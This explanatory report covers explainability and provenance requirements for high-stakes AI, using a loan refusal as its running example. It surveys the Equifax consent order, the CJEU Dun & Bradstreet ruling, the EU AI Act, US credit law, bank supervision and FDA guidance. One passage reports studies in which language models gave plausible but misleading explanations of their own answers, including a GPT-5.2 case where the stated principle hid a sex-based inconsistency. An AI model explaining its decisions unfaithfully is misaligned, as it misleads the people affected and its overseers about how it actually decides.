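# Explainability and Provenance Tracking as Requirements for High-Stakes AI Systems

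## What explainability and provenance mean, and who needs them

Explainability is the extent to which people can learn why an AI system produced a particular output. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of the data, the model and the decision events that led to that output. Both matter most when lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI to help make decisions about individuals. An error can deprive someone of a home or a treatment, and the person harmed usually cannot see how the error happened.

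Earlier systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind each diagnosis. A machine-learning model has no such list because training sets its numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, from past examples. Even its developers may be unable to say why it produced a particular result.

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications. The lender refuses an applicant who earns €2,400 a month, spends 46% of it (€1,104) on debt, missed two payments in the last year and has 14 months of credit history. The applicant wants to know why, and whether the lender used correct information.

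### Explanations

An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced a particular output. The lender might tell the applicant that the debt share and the missed payments affected the decision most. It might instead give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the outcome, such as a lower debt share.

Official bodies define explainability in different ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition. US regulators define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, focuses on the people affected, who should be able to understand how the system arrived at its outcome. A table of numerical weights could meet the US definition without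 helping an affected person understand the outcome.

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method because a person can read its computation as the reasons for its output. For example, a simple scorecard adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment, and a total below a cut-off leads to a refusal. For models that nobody can read like this, analysts use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training, for example by altering the applicant's details slightly and measuring how the score changes. The policy paper *Explainable AI Policy* argues that policymakers often overlook which approach an organisation has used, and that they should distinguish between the two, especially in high-risk settings.

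A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates it from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation may still be wrong about the computation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give a practical test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases. If missed payments really weighed heavily in an applicant's score, an otherwise identical applicant with a clean record should get a noticeably better one.

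Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two scientific models that predict a phenomenon equally well, though only one shares the phenomenon's real structure. A scientist given a faithful explanation of one model cannot tell from it which of the two she has. Similarly, suppose a creditor in the loan case reported one of the missed payments by mistake. The model would still have counted missed payments, as the explanation says, but no study of the model would uncover the false entry that harmed the applicant.

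### Provenance of data, models and decisions

To find that mistake, someone has to trace the entry back to its source. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for such tracing, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering something. Its basic elements are entities, activities and agents. Here the missed-payment entry is an entity, the creditor's upload of payment records is an activity, and the creditor is an agent responsible for that upload.

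Provenance can apply to data, to a model or to a single decision. Data provenance covers where a dataset or one of its entries came from and how it was changed or handled since. Model provenance covers the training data, code and settings that produced a particular version of a model. The provenance of a single decision covers the inputs as they were at the time, the model version that ran, the output and what people then did with it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) introduced that term for the chain of inputs that leads to a decision and the effects that follow from it. The paper focuses on systems run jointly by several organisations, where people usually lose track of data once it passes to another organisation or piece of software. Much lending works like this, because lenders buy payment histories from credit reporting agencies, which collect them from other creditors.

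| Question about the refused loan | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Which facts counted against the applicant? | An explanation |
| What change would have led to approval? | A counterfactual explanation |
| Who reported the missed payments, and did anyone dispute them? | Data provenance |
| Which past loans went into training the model? | Model provenance |
| Which model version ran, and did an employee review the result? | Provenance of the decision |

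Gaps in such records have harmed borrowers. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2025), described several in a consent order against Equifax, one of the largest American credit reporting agencies. When Equifax removed an entry after a dispute, it normally hid the entry and kept an electronic trace to stop the same information from returning. In some cases it "hard deleted" the entry and kept no record, so nothing blocked the information if it was submitted again. Where a trace existed, the block worked only if a new submission matched the old one almost exactly, so a deleted debt could reappear after it was sold to another collector. Employees had to gather information on earlier disputes from several systems and reconstruct the results.

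The same order covers a failure in the scoring software. On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores, and until 8 April some models measured date-based facts from a fixed date instead of the current one. By Equifax's analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. The CFPB found that the company had introduced test code into a live system. The applicant's "two missed payments in the last year" is one example of a date-based fact. A faithful explanation of an affected score would have listed the miscalculated facts as reasons without showing that they were wrong. To identify the people affected, an investigator needs to know which code ran on which day.

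Provenance can show that a system used an input, but W3C cautions that use does not establish influence. A painter, for example, may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, a lender's log may list an applicant's bank statements among the inputs even though they had no effect on the model's decision, and only an explanation would reveal that. Most people also could not read the log, because raw provenance is a graph of linked items. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, worked with a credit reporting agency on a simulated credit-card system and concluded that provenance is not itself an explanation. Their software searches the graph for the few items relevant to a given question and describes them in sentences written for a given reader. Kalo and Guha (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations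 for AI Systems using Provenance*, also find that raw provenance is often too detailed for users. They distinguish feature-based explanations, which identify the influential inputs, from trace-based explanations, which describe the steps by which a system reached a result and often draw on provenance.

### What four parties need

A person affected by a decision needs grounds to contest it. Huynh and colleagues include this in their definition of an explanation, which should let the recipient understand the decision and, where necessary, act on it. In their example of a refused card applicant, one of the drafted sentences mentions only an automated scoring system, the application and an agency's credit score. The applicant learns where to look, but not which fact to dispute. If told that two missed payments counted against the application, the applicant could check them against bank records.

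The operator, here the lender's staff, needs a warning of errors before acting on them. If an employee learns that the short credit history led to the refusal, and knows that the applicant recently arrived from a country where they have a long credit record, the employee has a reason to review the decision. The warning helps only if the employee is allowed to act on it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that human supervision can easily become a formality, and argues that supervisors need the authority to reject or modify a system's recommendations.

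An auditor needs evidence that can be checked. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. The stored inputs and the exact model version are much better evidence than the lender's word that the missed payments affected the decision, because the auditor can use them to run the case again. Verma and colleagues also distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own team, from external ones. Internal teams can correct faults during development, but outsiders tend not to regard them as independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

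A regulator needs proof of compliance on request, whether for one complaint or a whole population, under laws that differ between countries. The Equifax order, for example, requires the company to keep everything about a dispute accessible in a single record for three years (one year for telephone recordings), including the consumer's submission, the creditor's reply and any changes to the file. Equifax must also be able to export the records for any subset of consumers in a reasonable time, in a form that standard software can read. An applicant would have little use for most of this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite similar international guidance for insurers, under which auditors and supervisors should receive more technical information than policyholders.

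### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability concerns whether humans can understand the system's processes and decisions, and auditability is whether the system can be independently and systematically evaluated. Transparency and explainability both help an auditor, but a system can have any one of the three properties and largely lack the others, even though people often use the terms interchangeably.

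The social network X is an example of transparency alone. In January 2026 it published code for the system that selects posts for users' feeds. Researchers interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found the code of little use. A language model now ranks the posts, and X released neither that model nor any information about its training data. It also withheld the weights it gives to different kinds of interaction, which it had disclosed in 2023. The researchers could not reproduce the recommendations, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said the code could not be used for real auditing work.

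Chatbots can supply explanations without having the other two properties. A proprietary language model can give a user readable reasons for an answer while its parameters and training data stay secret. Mayne and colleagues tested how informative such explanations are across 18 language models, some proprietary and some with published parameters. Other models predicted each one's answer to a slightly altered case, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors, so they contained real information about how the models decide. But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the altered case wrong after reading them.

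In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. Nobody could have detected this inconsistency from the first explanation alone. The researchers found it by running more cases, but a person who has only one answer and no record of which model produced it may be unable to do the same.

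A regulator could audit the Apple Card's credit decisions even though many customers had no insight into their terms. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. US law required the issuing bank, Goldman Sachs, to give reasons only for refusals. The New York State Department of Financial Services ran a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 applications and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The audit still involved some explanation, since the bank gave the department reasons for individual decisions when asked, but the bank had no way to give those reasons to the customers concerned. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) takes the separation of auditing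 from explanation much further with zero-knowledge auditing, in which a cryptographic proof lets an auditor confirm a fact about a system without seeing the information behind it.

### What can be added later

A lender planning such a system has to work out which of these properties it must build in from the start, because some can be added later. If the lender keeps the model and the applicant's inputs, for example, an analyst can compute a post-hoc explanation of the refusal years later, even with a method that did not exist at the time.

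Other properties are lost unless someone records them. Credit files change as creditors send new data, so the missed-payment entry as it stood on the day of the refusal may survive only if the lender stored a copy that day. Similarly, if engineers overwrite a training dataset and keep no record of its contents, the finished model contains no list they could use to restore it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which deals mainly with decisions about objects such as images and registry entries, sets a strict standard that a reader should be able to understand the decision from one record made when it was issued.

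Huynh and colleagues' system has both kinds of property. Their explanation service runs beside the main application, and engineers can add a new type of explanation without changing the application, in as little as two hours of work per sentence. But the application must send the service the relevant data each time it makes a decision. If the lender never logged who reported the missed payments, a sentence added next year cannot include that name when explaining this year's refusal.

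## What laws and supervisors require

In the EU, data protection law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires documenting data, keeping logs and supervising systems in use. The United States has no comparable general law, but its credit statutes require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and its bank supervisors and medical-device regulator publish guidance on models.

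### Explanations under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights when a company's fully automated decision significantly affects them. They may obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", give their point of view and contest the result. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have that right.

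A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic it had used, but the agency objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency had already told CK her score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed nothing more after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that CK had received enough information.

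CK went back to court, where a more serious fault emerged. The information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The agency had explained a different result from the one used to refuse her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose at least the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

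By contrast, the Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form that lets her understand which data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because a person could not readily understand either. But a company must explain its processing even when it is complex. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

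The requirement to explain what the agency "actually" did matters in CK's case because "equal weighting" was easy to understand but did not account for the refusal. The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the agency would have to explain why and how it had reached the real one. An explanation under the GDPR therefore has to be faithful as well as readable, although the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness.

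For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. For example, the refused borrower might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if her debt share had been below 38%. Such an explanation is short and gives the borrower something to aim for. An explanation based on date of birth or sex would help CK less because she could hardly act on it, though it might alert her to discrimination.

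The Court also rejected trade secrecy as a general ground for refusal. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

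The judgment leaves verification mostly to authorities and courts. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, so a person who suspects that an explanation is false may be unable to test it alone. Checking the underlying data is easier. The Court pointed out that a separate part of the right of access lets people see their data and check its accuracy. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles them to any available information about the source of data that a company did not collect from them. The borrower could use that right to find out where the false record of a missed payment came from, but only if the lender or credit agency recorded the source.

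### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop or market AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A credit agency that sells a scoring model is a provider, and a lender that uses it is a deployer. A lender that builds its own model is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that providers outside the EU must also comply if they place systems on the EU market.

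The strictest rules concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, exam grading, pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision based on such a system's output can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, consolidated text).

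The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions. It also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, so a fully automated loan refusal normally falls under the GDPR instead.

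Article 86 therefore matters most when an employee takes part in the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, that legislators deliberately made the article broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. On a common view, that rule did not apply if a human examined each case, even if that person was inclined to trust the machine. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 must still reach somewhat further and cover any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the outcome.

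Article 6(3) of the Act exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. If deployers could invoke this exemption themselves, they could avoid explaining decisions by playing down the system's role. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that Article 86 does not cover a system exempted at the provider's level, but that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot escape the article by claiming to have used the system only in a minor way. The exemption should not arise in credit scoring, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

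Going by the text, Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules, but it changed the date only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged except for provisions with their own dates.

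Article 86 probably does little in practice yet. The right it grants concerns high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions and does not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of most high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today. A court might read these provisions more generously, but someone refused a loan in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

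Borrowers also have rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the creditor for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. This right applies even if the processing is not fully automated.

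### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor to give specific reasons when it takes adverse action, such as refusing a loan. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the creditor 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must contain the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The creditor cannot give as its only reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards.

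Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The notice must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

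It even suggests ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. A creditor may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. It may also compare them with the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. With invented points for the borrower in the loan case, the comparisons could look like this:

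| Factor | Borrower's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 35 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| Income | 25 | 28 | 3 | 30 | 5 |

If the lender reports two reasons, comparing the borrower with people who barely passed yields debt share and missed payments. Comparing the same borrower with all applicants, using the same model, yields missed payments and a short credit history. The commentary permits both methods, so accurate reasons can still depend on a choice of baseline that the borrower never sees.

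US law requires less than the Court of Justice in that it allows a lender to give a bare list of factors, which would tell CK little about the principles behind her score. But it also requires the lender to disclose every principal reason, so a lender that offered only a counterfactual about debt share would probably breach Regulation B if the missed payments were also a principal reason.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a requirement to disclose where the data came from. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and the right to dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The notice does not name the creditor that reported a particular missed payment, so the applicant has to look for that name in the report.

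For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. No general rule requires the lender to keep a runnable copy of the model.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor cannot use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that creditors cannot tick the closest item on the regulation's sample form when the real reason is something else, such as a particular kind of purchase. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed an explicit statement that complexity is no defence, but left in place the statute, Regulation B and the commentary, which contain no exception for machine learning.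 In November 2025 the bureau proposed amendments to Regulation B on unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but these would not change the duty to give specific reasons.

### Data and records under the AI Act

An explanation given to one borrower depends on information gathered much earlier. The AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for most of that work.

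Article 10 deals with the data for training, validating and testing a model. The provider must have data governance practices that cover how it collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also cover preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation, as well as the assumptions behind the data, possible biases and any gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors. A provider that trains on past loan records therefore has to know which lenders supplied them and how it handled missing values. Article 10 does not require it to trace each entry back to the creditor that reported it.

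Privacy can conflict with record-keeping. The Digital Omnibus introduced Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor may therefore find a record of the test but not the data needed to repeat it.

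Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, its general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and the provenance and main characteristics of the training data. The provider must also describe how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data, and include dated and signed test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market. The documentation is intended for authorities, and these articles give a refused borrower no right to see it.

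Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must at least include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act gives no such list for credit scoring or hiring. A lender's log might therefore satisfy a narrow reading of Article 12 without containing the borrower's inputs as they stood when the loan was refused, which an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision.

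Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records required by financial services law. Disputes over a decision can last much longer than six months. CK's case reached the Court of Justice more than two years after the Austrian federal court had ruled in her favour, and the judgment came in 2025. A deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the relevant entries long before then. Someone investigating a refusal three years later might have complete documentation of how the provider built the model but no record of what it did in that case.

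Articles 13 and 14 are about people who work with the system. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This qualification gives providers some room to argue that a system has no such ability, but they would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output.

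Article 14 requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Without that notice, a borrower might never know to ask for an explanation under Article 86.

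Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models many companies build on. Article 53 requires their providers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the web domains they used most heavily. Because the summary is organized by source, readers can't use it to determine whether a particular document is in the training data. The duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, while providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

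### Postponed dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules in Articles 10 to 14, 19 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so a provider can keep selling further copies. Existing systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without a significant design change.

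This transition could exempt many credit models for years. Lenders retrain these models regularly, so the exemption's effect will depend partly on whether retraining on newer loans counts as a significant change in design, which the amending regulation does not settle.

The European Parliament and Council gave the lack of technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical terms, and the Act presumes that a system that conforms to the standard meets that requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The Commission then extended the deadline to August 2025, which the bodies also missed.

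By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had completed one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It concerns how a provider organises its work, and gives no presumption that the provider's logs or explanations are adequate. The standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, is still a draft. It went out for formal comment in May 2026 and is not yet harmonised.

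Outsiders have trouble following how AI standards are developed, although the standards will largely determine what providers do in practice. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

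### US bank supervisors

American banks also answer to supervisors who examine how they manage their models. From 2011 the main guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7, which called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in full in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

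The new guidance is much less demanding. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its only point about documentation is the general one that adequate records support good risk management. The regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

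When a bank validates a model, its staff assess whether the design is conceptually sound. The guidance suggests that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theoretical construction. It doesn't name specific interpretability measures or set a threshold. It also acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methodology, but recommends that banks still develop an understanding of the design and development data.

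The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers other machine-learning models, so it applies to an ordinary credit model but not to a language model that assesses loan applications. Banks decide on suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes. The OCC, the national bank regulator, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also wrote there that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, and it withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

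A bank that refuses a loan with the help of a language model must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, even though its supervisors have issued no model guidance for that case. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which protects the applicant, while SR 26-2 deals with the risk that a bad model poses to the bank.

### AI in medical devices

In the US, whether medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on whether its recommendations can be explained. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends a treatment or diagnosis to a health professional can fall outside the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's notes might qualify. The exclusion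 does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, such as a program that detects tumours on a scan.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation. The professional should also be able to see which patient information the software used and whether any was missing. Developers have a commercial reason to do so, since software outside the definition avoids FDA review.

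In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek authorisation for AI that counts as a medical device. The draft recommends that they describe the model's inputs, outputs and development, as well as where the data came from, how experts annotated them and how well they represent the intended patients. Test data should be independent of the training data. The draft also recommends that labelling tell users about the device's performance and limits, possibly in a model card, which is a short standardised summary.

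Retraining complicates provenance because the device in a hospital may no longer be the version that the FDA reviewed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains what such a plan should contain. The recommendations in all three documents are not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores them still has to convince the FDA by other means that its device is safe and effective.

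In the EU, AI in medical devices will have to meet both device law and the AI Act from August 2028. The Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has to specify those cases by August 2027, so manufacturers do not yet know exactly which documentation and logging duties they will face.

### Whether the EU rules demand too much or too little

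Critics disagree about whether the postponement went too far or solved too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems. In her view, the Digital Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and bought the EU time without fixing the underlying problem. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were more pleased with the extra time.

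Consumer groups consider the rules too weak. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, warns that Article 86 could become a purely formal obligation. BEUC wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked and would have to give prompt reasons for any refusal. It also wants explanations to give consumers enough information to recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to the authorities. Other civil society groups were pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

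Both complaints may be partly right because they concern different parts of the law. Providers must produce a long list of documents, while the person affected has a single article that requires an explanation of a decision's "main elements" without defining them. BEUC's proposal would add to the burden, since a deployer would struggle to describe a provider's training data in every refusal letter. It would be easier to give the person a short explanation and a right to have an authority inspect the rest, as in the Court of Justice's trade-secret procedure.

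Nobody has had to comply with the postponed duties yet, so there is little evidence on their costs or benefits. EU legislators accepted that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, but they attributed this to late standards and unprepared national authorities. That is a better reason to finish the standards than to cut the duties. CK's experience supports BEUC's concern about enforcement, since she still had no adequate explanation when the Court of Justice decided her case in 2025, despite a final court ruling in 2019.

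### The duties compared

Some of these duties require a particular result. The GDPR and Article 86 of the EU AI Act require that the person receive an understandable account of the decision, and Regulation B requires that the reasons match the factors the lender actually scored. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require that deployers be able to interpret the output and override it. Other duties, in Articles 10, 11, 12, 19, 26 and 53, mainly require organisations to create, keep or publish certain information.

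None of the duties prescribes an explanation method or requires an interpretable model. Regulation B comes closest to prescribing a method, but its commentary allows alternatives to the comparisons it describes. A lender may use a model that nobody can interpret and explain it afterwards, but the lender remains responsible if the explanation is wrong.

| Duty | Who must comply | Required content | Date |
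|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Company responsible for the automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied; the person's data and any available information on their source | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of an Annex III system | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its face, with little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
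| Consumer Credit Directive | Creditor using automated processing | Explanation of the credit assessment, human review | 20 November 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | US creditor | Specific principal reasons, based on factors actually considered or scored; records for 25 months | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | US lender using a credit report | Name of the agency, right to dispute, any score used and its main factors | In force |
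| AI Act, Article 10 | Provider of a high-risk system | Governance of data origin, preparation, bias and gaps | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Technical documentation, including design and data provenance | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Automatic logging of relevant events | Same dates |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Output that deployers can interpret; design for effective oversight | Same dates |
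| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Logs for at least six months; deployers also assign oversight and notify people | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Public summary of training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly above $30 billion in assets | No enforceable content; interpretability measures are one option | 17 April 2026 |
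| FDA guidance on AI devices | Device manufacturer | Recommended description of model, data, performance and planned changes | Final guidance on change plans, December 2024; draft on submissions, January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Developer seeking exclusion from device rules | Basis for each recommendation that a professional can review | Revised January 2026 |

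## Turning the requirements into tests

None of these laws sets a pass mark, so a lender that wants to know whether its system complies has to decide what to measure and which result counts as a failure. Verma and colleagues count the lack of standard metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI. For now, organisations mostly choose their own metrics.

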